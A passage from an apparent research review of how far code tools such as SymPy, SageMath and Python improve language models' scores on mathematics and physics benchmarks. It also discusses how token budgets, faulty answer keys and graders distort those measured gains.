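| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 91% | 54.9% | 58.1% | +3.2 |
| o4-mini | 95% | 92% | 78.1% | 76.1% | −2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 48.9% | 46.2% | −2.7 |
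| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 87% | 78.5% | 69.5% | −9.0 |

Code helped GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models, by far the most, and did not help o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two strongest. Models tend to get variants of the same problem right or wrong together, and Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the whole test carries about as much information as 1,440 independent problems. Each total is therefore uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, which makes the small changes uncertain too. Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss is too large for this to explain, and it did worse with code on every type of problem.

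SymPy's score probably explains much of the pattern. It solves 39.2% of the problems, more than twice as many as GPT-4o without code but half as many as o4-mini. Handing a problem to SymPy therefore helps GPT-4o, but o4-mini would be handing it to a weaker solver. GPT-4o's results with code are also similar to SymPy's. GPT-4o solved 57.1% of the problems with added symbols, compared with SymPy's 56.7%, and 59.3% of those with repeated random numbers, compared with 57.8%.

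Some of the losses may also come from the wording of the prompts. One told the model not to use code, and the other said "Please use Python to solve the question." Models given the second prompt may have used Python where they would have done better without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a strong model does worse when it can choose whether to run code. The two strongest models also date from spring 2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

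### Where the algebra systems failed

SymPy could not simplify two of the five hard disguises to 1. One is the sinh expression above. The other is

(tan x + tan((Q − 1)x)) / ((1 − tan x · tan((Q − 1)x)) · tan Qx)

The addition formula for tangents reduces everything except the last factor to tan Qx, so the whole expression equals 1. The models could simplify both disguised expressions on their own and solved many of the variants that contained them.

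Shalyt and colleagues also found that some models could solve variants that Mathematica, Wolfram Alpha and SymPy could not. They report that Wolfram Alpha returned a false result, which they don't print, for the limit above with three added symbols. The correct answer is A·e^(C/4). A false result is worse than none because the model gets little sign that the formula is wrong.

On problem 122, an integral, the algebra systems and GPT-4o each failed on their own, although GPT-4o had considered a correct substitution. Shalyt and colleagues then told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution first and use a computer algebra system on the result, and Mathematica solved the simplified integral. This can work because, as in the sample integral, the hard part is finding u = eˣ/x, and any system can then integrate 1/(1 + u). But problem 122 is a single example, and the researchers supplied the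 strategy, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have divided the work this way by itself.

Neural networks can also help inside the algebra system. Shafiq and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which a network chose the next integration rule and SymPy applied it. The solutions took a sixth as many steps, and a bad choice could not produce a wrong answer because SymPy detected rules that did not apply.

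### SageMath on research problems

ASyMOB gives the model the formula it needs to work on. Snopov and Magai's SageMath study, published in July 2026, is closer to how mathematicians use these systems, which includes computing examples, looking for patterns and testing guesses. Its 133 problems come from RealMath, a collection based on recent research papers. Snopov and Magai kept only problems whose answers a program can check, then had a language model remove those SageMath would not help with. The second filter cut the pool from 300 problems to 219, so the results do not apply to research mathematics in general.

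Each model could make up to 15 tool calls per problem, and each run of SageMath code could last up to 45 seconds. The last column of the table counts the runs that ended in an error message, not including those that ran out of time.

| Model | Bare model | With SageMath | Tool gain, in points | Error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 27.8 | 135 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 17.3 | 206 |
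| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 15.8 | 459 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 30.8% | 42.1% | 11.3 | 246 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.7% | 72.9% | 11.3 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | 10.5 | 150 |
| GLM 5.2 | 53.4% | 62.4% | 9.0 | 139 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 7.5 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 7.5 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.4% | 66.9% | 7.5 | 62 |
| Fugu-Ultra | 66.9% | 72.9% | 6.0 | 38 |
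| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.7% | 66.9% | 5.3 | 236 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 3.8 | 313 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 69.9% | 3.0 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | 1.5 | 323 |

(Fugu-Ultra is a system that coordinates several agents, not a single model.)

The average gain is 9.7 points and the median is 7.5. The smallest gains, such as Kimi's two problems, could be due to chance. With SageMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven problems it had missed without it and missed three it had solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. But all fifteen systems improved, which would be very unlikely if the setup made no difference.

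One of the problems shows how SageMath can help a strong model. It asks for the number of arrangements of 1 to 2n that go down, up, down and so on, are their own inverse, and contain no four entries in increasing order. The answer has to use the Motzkin numbers, a well-known sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51, 127. GPT-5.5 had SageMath list the arrangements for small n and count them, which gave 1, 2, 6, 14, 35, 89. It then wrote a faster program to extend the sequence and searched for a combination of Motzkin numbers that matched:

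Mₙ₊₁ − 2Mₙ₋₁ + Mₙ₋₃

For n = 6 this is 127 − 2·21 + 4 = 89. Counting arrangements like this by hand would take a long chain of thought with many chances for error. This may be why strong models gained here but not on ASyMOB, where they could already do the algebra better than the tool. The average gain was largest in combinatorics, where accuracy rose from 41% to 60%, and smallest in partial differential equations, at 2.2 percentage points.

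Computation doesn't help with every kind of research task. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was run on five of the prompts with and without Python. It found the concept in 9 of 25 runs without Python and 3 of 25 with it. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that Python helped.

### Errors and recoveries

Four kinds of Python error made up 87% of the 2,547 error messages. Type errors were the most common (786 cases) and usually meant that a model had mishandled SageMath's mathematical objects. Another 664 were name errors, where the code used a variable that didn't exist, typically because each call started a new session without anything the model had defined in earlier calls. The prompt that Snopov and Magai print doesn't mention this, so some of these errors may be due more to the setup than to the models. Still,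 Opus 4.7 and Fugu-Ultra made none. Grok 4.3 accounted for 248 of the 336 syntax errors, because it repeatedly wrote whole programs on one line in a way that Python doesn't allow.

After a failed call, GPT-5.5's next call succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 16% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 often started searches that were far too large, and 41% of its calls timed out. It then tried variations of the same search. Snopov and Magai conclude that the ability to recover separates effective agents from ineffective ones, but their results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 both gained 7.5 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which recovered 71% of the time, gained 5.3. The recovery rate also depends on what went wrong, since a misspelled name is much easier to fix than a search that would take days.

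Most runs ended within three or four rounds or used all 15 calls. GPT-5.5, Fugu-Ultra and the two Opus models finished more than half of the problems within four rounds. DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi reached the call limit on 86 to 90 of the 133 problems. Snopov and Magai suggest that strong models mainly use SageMath to check answers they have already worked out, while weaker ones search for answers by computing. Four problems were solved by none of the fifteen systems with SageMath, although at least one model had solved each of them without it.

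### How much of the gain comes from SageMath?

The models with SageMath could also look up its documentation, and they had a different prompt and far more text to work with. The documentation probably made little difference, since eleven of the fifteen systems looked something up ten times or fewer in the whole test. The extra text is a much bigger problem for judging how much SageMath itself helped.

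Qwen 3.7-Max, which gained the most, used about 2,300 tokens per problem without SageMath and 230,000 with it. Only 4% of its solving time went into running SageMath code, and Snopov and Magai describe its reasoning as very long. Its bare score may be low mainly because it hardly reasoned when it had to answer directly. Some of its 27.8 points could then come from thinking for longer, which needs no tool. (If the token counts include the earlier conversation again at every turn, they exaggerate the difference, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 99.)

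Snopov and Magai argue that the token budget is not the bottleneck, because MiniMax used 16 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 19.6 points lower. But this compares two different models. The study didn't test MiniMax or Qwen with the same number of tokens and no SageMath, so it doesn't show what they would have scored under those conditions.

Longer work probably doesn't explain all of the gains, however, since Kimi used 205,000 tokens per problem with SageMath and gained almost nothing. The gains also vary by subject in a way that fits a benefit from computation. With SageMath, the models made about a third fewer errors in combinatorics and about 15% fewer in number theory, so the difference is not just that they had more room to improve in combinatorics. Computation probably gives GPT-5.5 and the Claude models a real benefit of a few points. Qwen's gain is the least reliable of the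 large ones.

Even that benefit may not require a computer algebra system. The most common operation in the models' code was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers, followed by listing combinations of items. Python's standard library can do both. Other frequent operations, such as factoring polynomials and finding the rank of a matrix, are available in SymPy. For some problems, the code did use SageMath's more specialized functions, such as those for knots and braids. Snopov and Magai did not run the same problems with plain Python, which would have shown how much these functions add.

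### Wolfram's tools compared with Python

In *MATHSENSEI*, Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with Wolfram Alpha, Python and web search on the same 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. To use Wolfram Alpha, the model wrote down its thoughts and then a query, and picked out the useful parts of the reply. To use Python, it wrote a program with SymPy. Finally, it wrote a solution based on everything it had collected.

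| Tools | All problems | Prealgebra | Number theory | Intermediate algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 55.7% | 30.2% | 16.2% |
| Web search | 38.7% | 63.3% | 39.6% | 16.3% |
| Wolfram Alpha | 42.6% | 58.5% | 37.8% | 31.5% |
| Python | 44.6% | 66.1% | 40.5% | 21.1% |
| Python, then Wolfram Alpha | 47.6% | 64.7% | 49.1% | 35.0% |

Python scored slightly higher overall, but Wolfram Alpha scored 10 points higher in intermediate algebra. Das and colleagues found that most of Python's errors there came from code that crashed or from objects the model could not express in Python. When a model could repair the crashed code, Python's score in intermediate algebra rose to 26.9%, which closed more than half the gap. Much of Wolfram Alpha's advantage therefore came from GPT-3.5-Turbo's poor programming, which is much less of a problem with current models.

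In a problem about rearranging the letters of NINE, the Python program calculated 4! = 24, ignoring the repeated N. The Wolfram Alpha query asked for the arrangements themselves, and the reply led to the correct answer, 12. Python could also have listed the arrangements and removed the duplicates, so the model's choice of method made the difference. The false limit in ASyMOB contradicts Das and colleagues' claim that Wolfram Alpha's answer is guaranteed to be correct if the query is.

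The workflow called its tools on every problem, even when it didn't need them. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the model scored 77.0% without tools and lower with every combination of tools. Das and colleagues examined 20 of these problems that the model solved without tools but failed with Python. In 18 of them the program was wrong, and it had typically used complicated SymPy objects for simple arithmetic.

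These results, and SciBench's finding that weaker models lost accuracy with Wolfram Language, are too old to show which tool suits a current model. A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no independent controlled test comparing Wolfram's current tools, including the Foundation Tool, with plain Python. Wolfram's own benchmarking project scores how well models turn English descriptions into Wolfram Language code, but it does not measure how much the code improves their answers. Its exercises come from a published textbook, so models may have seen them in training.

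*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) is the closest recent comparison of two languages, but it did not test Wolfram Language. It trained a model to solve arithmetic word problems in prose, in Python or in the proof-checking language Lean. As the problems grew from two operations to six, accuracy fell from 69% to 11% in prose but stayed at 86% or higher in Python and Lean. Overall, Python scored 95.0% and Lean 94.6%. Python alone was right on 16 questions and Lean alone on 14, which is not a meaningful difference. Wolfram Language would probably do about as well on simple calculations like these if a model could write it equally fluently. Any advantage is more likely to appear on difficult integrals, where Mathematica is stronger than SymPy, and on questions that need Wolfram's data.

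## Do the strongest models still gain from tools in competition and research mathematics?

School competitions became a popular test for language models because each problem has a short answer that a program can check. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder, and so is IMOAnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems with short answers. In 2025, xAI reported AIME and HMMT scores for its model Grok 4 with Python. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, xAI should have left these scores out because students take the contests by hand. The objection is fair when the scores are compared with students' scores, but it doesn't apply to measuring how much a model gains from tools.

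Models soon scored so high on AIME that tools could add little. In Lin and Xu's 2025 experiment, Qwen3-8B still scored about 17 points higher on AIME 2025 with Python than without it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 94.2% on the same contest without any tool. A tool could add at most 5.8 points to that score, or fewer than two problems. MathArena, a testing platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, has retired all its competition tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives saturation and contamination as the reasons.

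### Two models tied at 99.2%

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared two open-weight models that had the same Python environment:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | Problems with at least one tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 92.5% | 77.3% | 99.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.3% | 66.4% |

At eight runs per problem, their usual number, 99.2% is 238 correct answers out of 240, so AIME could hardly have separated the two models. The shares in the last column probably cover more than AIME, since a single run without a call would already lower the share to 99.6%. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of Python, 137 tokens on average, that built on earlier results, while MiniMax's were more than twice as long and tended to redefine everything.

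The comparison doesn't include either model's score without Python, so we can't tell whether MiniMax needed Python less. The near-tie on IMOAnswerBench gives some support to the idea that it did, because both models still fail on almost a quarter of the problems, so a ceiling effect can't explain the similar scores. MiniMax may have called Python exactly where it needed to, or it may have skipped calls that would have helped.

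### Teaching a model to use Python

Cheng and colleagues made this comparison to choose a teacher model for training Qwen3 models that already reasoned well in words but hardly ever used Python when they had it. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems harder than AIME, Qwen3-30B-Thinking made almost no tool calls in 400 runs, but its accuracy fell from 66.0% without the tool to 58.0% with it. Since the model hardly used Python, the drop must have come from the changed prompt or from chance.

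The smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, but that result is less certain. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) gave the same model Python on five sets of competition problems. Its average went from 65.0% to 62.6%, with a margin of error of almost six points on each figure, and its score on BeyondAIME rose by two points.

When an untrained model does call Python, the call may come too late to help. In one example, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count arrangements, treating two as the same if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The standard method, Burnside's lemma, averages the number of arrangements that each symmetry leaves unchanged. The model worked this out in words and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which is impossible for a count. It then made its only tool call, copying its wrong assumptions into the program. The program used integer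 division, which dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

In the first stage of training, the student imitated solutions written by a teacher model. A student that learned from GPT-OSS-120B averaged 29.3 tool calls per BeyondAIME problem. One that learned from MiniMax averaged 1.2, wrote almost twice as much, and was less accurate. Training on problems that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without raised the 4B student's HMMT score with Python to 75.0%, compared with 69.6% for randomly chosen problems.

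The same training badly damaged the student's bare performance:

| Training of the 4B model | BeyondAIME, bare | Bare answers cut off at the length limit | BeyondAIME, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Solutions with Python only | 34.1% | 44% | 53.5% |
| Solutions with and without Python | 49.0% | 19% | 53.0% |

Without an interpreter, the student trained only on Python solutions still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there until it ran out of tokens. Its tool gain would be 19.4 points, but even with Python it scored slightly lower than the original model did without it. A large tool gain can therefore mean that training has made the model worse without tools. To rule this out, a study also needs the model's score without tools from before the training.

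Mixing in solutions without Python repaired most of the damage. The next stage, reinforcement learning on very hard problems, rewarded correct answers but not tool calls. Of three versions of the 30B model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 rounds of imitation, only the 8-round version could go through this stage without collapsing.

The finished model, TRICE-30B, no longer shows the damage:

| Test | Original model, bare | TRICE-30B, bare | TRICE-30B with Python | Tool gain, in points | Share of errors removed |
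|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 93% |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% | 10.8 | 59% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% | 11.5 | 40% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% | 8.0 | 29% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 17% |

APEX is a small set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero. Without tools, TRICE-30B matches or beats the original model on all five tests. The 4B version improved on four of them but lost 3.3 points on AIME. Python raised TRICE-30B's AIME score by 10.0 points, which removed almost all of its errors and left little room for a larger gain. The gains on the harder tests were about the same size, even though those tests left far more room for improvement.

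Hwang and colleagues trained a 4B model to write one short plan in words and do everything else in code. Imitation alone lowered its average to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.1%. They compare this with the original model's 65.0% without Python. The 13.1-point lead therefore combines the effects of the training and the tool, and could hide a drop in the model's score without Python, like the one in the table above.

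Scores without tools also can't be compared directly across papers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 82.5% on AIME 2025 without tools when Cheng and colleagues tested it, and 73.1% when Hwang and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues allowed 80,000 tokens per answer and Hwang and colleagues allowed 32,000, which probably explains much of the difference. That 9.4-point difference is about as large as TRICE-30B's entire gain from tools.

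### Questions from research papers

MathArena replaced the contests with ArXivMath, a monthly set of questions with exact answers drawn from new research papers. Models answered without tools until August 2026. Since then, each has run inside a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, with Python and SageMath. They have no internet access because the answers are in public papers.

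The change could have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but MathArena made the questions harder in the same update. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the choice of coding agent has little effect on the scores. This compares one set of tools with another, so it doesn't show how much tools help. GPT-6.1 Sol, their best-scoring model, scored 96.5% on the August questions and about 91% on those from September and October. Even on the harder questions, the best models have little room left to improve.

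*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, who had to avoid questions that were difficult only because of the computation. The first round of tests, in spring 2026, ran without code execution. In earlier trials with it, the models had tried brute force, run out of time, and generally done worse than without it.

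In September they tested newer models with code execution and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with both, compared with 68 with web search alone. The difference is very unlikely to be luck. Even in the least favourable case, where the model solved 32 questions only with code and 10 only without it, an exact test gives p below 0.001.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from running code. The run with code also used a higher reasoning setting. Without code, the model often used up its tokens on repeated web searches and gave no answer to 16 questions. If it had solved all of those, it would have reached 84, and the remaining lead of six questions could easily be chance. The benefit of calculation could therefore be from a few points to about twenty.

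### FrontierMath tests the model together with Python

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model run Python as often as it likes within a limit of a million tokens. Each run can take up to 30 seconds and use libraries such as SymPy, but keeps nothing from earlier runs. The model submits its answer as a Python function, which the grader runs, also for up to 30 seconds. So even a model that never called the Python tool could leave part of the calculation to the grader. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gave the same access.

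A standard FrontierMath score measures how well a model does with tools, so it doesn't show that the model could do as well without them. When one model scores higher than another, the scores alone don't show whether it reasons better or uses Python better.

| Best model at the time, or newer model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
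| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

The launch figure comes from henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The next two are in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last two are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one of the 41 private problems in the revised tier. It also solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved before.

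Part of the jump in scores between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol may come from Epoch AI's June 2026 revision, which corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. If all 19 had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the original version. The rest of the rise in scores is far too large for the revision to explain.

Web search may have mattered as well as Python. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an earlier analysis of FrontierMath runs, reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. It was the only model that could search the web, but it was also a different system from the others, so this is only weak evidence that search helped. In a closer comparison, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in ChatGPT, with search and code, and six in Epoch AI's usual setup.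 It solved only four of the same problems in both, which also shows how much a single run can vary.

### Have the models outgrown the tool, or the tests?

The small gains from tools on contests may arise because better models can now do in words what used to take a program, or because the tests have become too easy to show a gain. Both are true on AIME. A model that gets nearly every problem right without tools doesn't need Python for those problems, but its score doesn't show whether Python would help on harder ones.

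If the tests showing little gain from Python are simply too easy, it should still help on problems that models get wrong without it. It should add little even there if models have learned to do the tool's work themselves. GPT-5.5 gained 14 points on MathConstraint's hard set and 7.5 points from SageMath on research problems, which supports the first explanation. TRICE-30B's gains on BeyondAIME and IMOAnswerBench also support it, though TRICE-30B is a much weaker model. The main evidence against it is ASyMOB, where the two strongest models didn't gain from code, but the tool there was a weaker solver than they were.

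So the ceiling explains the contest results better than absorption does, at least for problems that involve a large search. Cheng and colleagues had another model label TRICE-30B's successful solutions and found that the code explored small cases or searched through possibilities more often than it did exact arithmetic. Better arithmetic in words would therefore not replace much of the code.

A model can also fail to gain from tools because it hasn't learned to use them. Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost eight points when it was offered Python, but after training it gained 11.5 on the same test, so the problems were suitable for Python all along. The Leipzig results may be another example. Models there did worse with code in the early trials, and a later one apparently did much better, which is the opposite of what absorption predicts. Stump and colleagues say that the newer models balance code and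 search with reasoning much better, but they give no scores for the early trials, so we can't calculate how the gain changed.

Better evidence would come from running several generations of models on one fixed set of problems, with and without Python and with the same token budget. The problems would have to be hard enough for scores to rise and easy enough for them to fall. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which a model has to prove or disprove in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Even if it had resolved none without tools, a gain of two problems would be too small to distinguish from luck. The effect of tools would be much easier to detect on problems that the model solves about half the time without them.

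## How much do tools help with science problems?

A mathematics problem usually comes with its definitions. In a science problem, somebody also has to decide which physical laws apply, what to ignore, and which constants and units to use. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics tests, includes an example from PRISM-Physics, a collection of advanced exercises. A diver drops from a board 10 metres high, and the task is to find the depth at which the water has slowed the diver to a tenth of the speed at the surface.

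During the fall only gravity matters, so the speed on impact is √(2·9.8·10) = 14 metres per second. In the water, the problem assumes that buoyancy cancels the diver's weight and that drag grows with the square of the speed. For a diver of mass m and a drag constant b,

m·dv/dt = −b·v²

Since v = dx/dt, this becomes dv/dx = −(b/m)·v, so the speed falls exponentially with the depth x:

v(x) = 14·e^(−bx/m)

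With b/m = 0.4 per metre, the answer is ln 10 / 0.4 = 5.76 metres.

Suppose a model instead treated the drag as proportional to the speed, as it is for slow motion through a thick liquid. The speed would then fall by the same amount with every metre, and a program would print 31.5 metres. The mistake shows up in the units, because the constant in that law would have to be per second, not per metre. Ordinary Python numbers carry no units, so the model has to check them itself.

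### GPT-5 on research-level physics

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, tested GPT-5 without tools, with a code interpreter, and with a code interpreter and web search. More than 50 physicists wrote 71 unpublished challenges based on their own research, and each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average. One is a public example and the other 70 form the test. Zhu and colleagues compare the challenges to warm-up exercises for a junior graduate student. The answers are long formulas or awkward numbers that are hard to guess. To allow automatic grading, the challenges are meant to state their conventions and units, which leaves the model fewer choices to make.

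GPT-5 attempted every challenge five times under each condition. It also attempted 187 smaller steps taken from the same challenges.

| GPT-5's results | Bare model | With code | With code and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the challenges | 5.7% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Challenges solved in at least four of five runs | 3 (4.3%) | 6 (8.6%) | 7 (10.0%) |
| Average accuracy on the smaller steps | 15.3% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
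| Smaller steps solved in at least four of five runs | 10.7% | 15.5% | 14.4% |

GPT-5 succeeded in 20 of 350 runs without code and 37 of 350 with it, a gain of 4.9 points, or about three and a half challenges out of 70. The uncertainty in this gain depends on how the 17 extra successes were spread across challenges. If they came from 17 different challenges, with no losses elsewhere, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 7 points. If code took three challenges from failing every run to succeeding every run, and added two successes on a fourth, the interval would run from about 0 to 10 points. The number of consistently solved challenges rose from three to six, which suggests that the gain was fairly concentrated, so the wider interval is probably more accurate. But that rise alone could easily be chance (p is at least 0.25).

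Extra reasoning is less likely to explain these results than the SageMath results. GPT-5 used about 31,000 tokens per run with code and 28,000 without, and the instructions differed by only a few words. Code therefore probably helped, though how much is uncertain.

The public example concerns a small quantum computer that spreads two units of information over four physical units, called qubits, so that it can detect errors. After each gate that acts on two qubits, an error occurs with probability p, and the 15 possible kinds of error are equally likely. The task is to find the fidelity, which measures how close the final state is to the intended one.

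An easier version has only two gates. Each gate leaves its two qubits in a linked state that three of the 15 errors do not disturb. The other 12 do, so the fidelity is

F = (1 − 12p/15)²

Without tools, GPT-5 got this right in all five attempts, as it did a second two-gate question in which the computer discards any run with a detected error. The full challenge has five gates and an extra qubit for catching errors. Each gate has 16 possible outcomes (no error or one of the 15), which makes 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations to sort into detected, harmless and harmful. A program can go through all of them. GPT-5 failed all five times without tools and succeeded four times with code. It had already handled the same kind of noise and the same discarding rule, so the obstacle seems to have been the number of cases more than the physics.

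With web search added, GPT-5 solved this example only twice in five runs, though a difference that small may be due to chance. Over the whole test, search added 2 points, or seven more successful runs out of 350. It also raised token use to about 343,000 per run, mostly because the model had to read the pages it retrieved. Zhu and colleagues intended search to have a small effect, and designed the challenges so that it would not find the answers.

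Scores without tools appear to have since risen by 30 points, about six times as much as code raised GPT-5's. On the original challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.29%, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs these challenges without an agent harness (the software that lets a model call tools repeatedly), so the scores are probably for models without tools.

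### Experts re-grade the tests

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, reported that many of the models' failures on physics tests came from errors in the tests. In one of these tests, CritPt, specialists reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges and found errors in 21. They repaired 19 and dropped two. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the 54 reviewed challenges that remained.

The repairs explain little of the rise from 32%. On the 56 challenges as originally worded, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% in the reviewers' own evaluation. It would have scored 66% even if it had failed all 14 challenges that nobody reviewed, so choosing an easier subset can't explain the rise either. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The official solutions are private, so the reviewers worked out their own and used a language model, instead of the official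 grading software, to compare the model's answers with them.

Ansari and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with tools enabled, while Artificial Analysis had used no agent harness, so some of the 50-point jump could be a tool gain. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% even though Ansari and colleagues gave it no tools, so the new grading and repairs must account for a large part of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose more than Gemini's, but it is also a stronger model, and a stronger model has more correct answers for a bad grader to reject. Running GPT-5.6 Sol without tools on the 54 corrected challenges would show how much of its gain came from tools.

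The corrected scores could be too high because each CritPt challenge had one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI, so a reviewer and a model could make the same mistake. But Anthropic's separate audit, which Ansari and colleagues describe, gave a similar result. After corrections to 31 problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

### How a faulty test distorts the tool gain

A wrong answer key can hide a gain from using tools. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a large test of expert knowledge, is about the apparent angles between four stars as seen by two observers moving relative to each other. It asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A model that calculates this correctly scores zero on the question, with or without a tool.

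If a share f of the problems is lost in both conditions, then

measured gain = (1 − f) · gain on the sound problems

In the extreme case, where every faulty CritPt challenge was impossible to score on and the 14 unreviewed challenges were faulty at the same rate as the rest, f would be 21/56. GPT-5's gain of 4.9 points would then be 7.8 points on the sound challenges. The real correction is probably smaller, because a faulty statement does not always lose the model a point. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reviewers' answers on more than half of the faulty challenges even before they were repaired.

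When a problem leaves out a convention, getting the expected answer can depend on luck, even with code. Challenge 44 in CritPt is to find the lowest energy of a small magnetic system, the Kitaev honeycomb model with 12 interacting spins. The matrix for 12 spins has 2¹² = 4,096 rows, which Python can easily handle, so code should help. But the challenge did not specify whether to use Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term of the energy multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A model could use Python to calculate the energy correctly under one convention and still be marked wrong because the expected answer used the other.

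A tool can also raise a model's score without improving its physics if the grader rejects correct answers because of their form. In PHYBench, a test that includes olympiad problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key has √6·P/18, which is the same quantity, but the grader gave no credit. SymPy automatically rewrites the first form as the second, so a model that passed its finished answer through SymPy would probably have earned the point, and the study would have counted it as a success for the tool.

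These are the scores on all six tests before and after the audit:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
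| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

Neither model had tools on the first three tests. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind Gemini before the audit and level with it afterwards. The change in grading removed a gap larger than most of the tool gains in this field, so a study that relies on a similar grader could easily report a large gain or loss that isn't real.

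The rise on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam needs more caution, because removing questions could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's whole gain. Reviewers looked only at the 98 questions that the model had failed in up to five attempts, judged 86 of them faulty, and removed those. Removing questions that a model gets wrong automatically raises its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 47.3% is about 95.5 correct answers out of 202, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. The reviewers may be right about the 86 questions, but nobody checked the ones the model got right, some of which may also have faulty keys. On PHYBench, by contrast, removing 13 questions could have added only 4 points, and most of the rise came from better grading.

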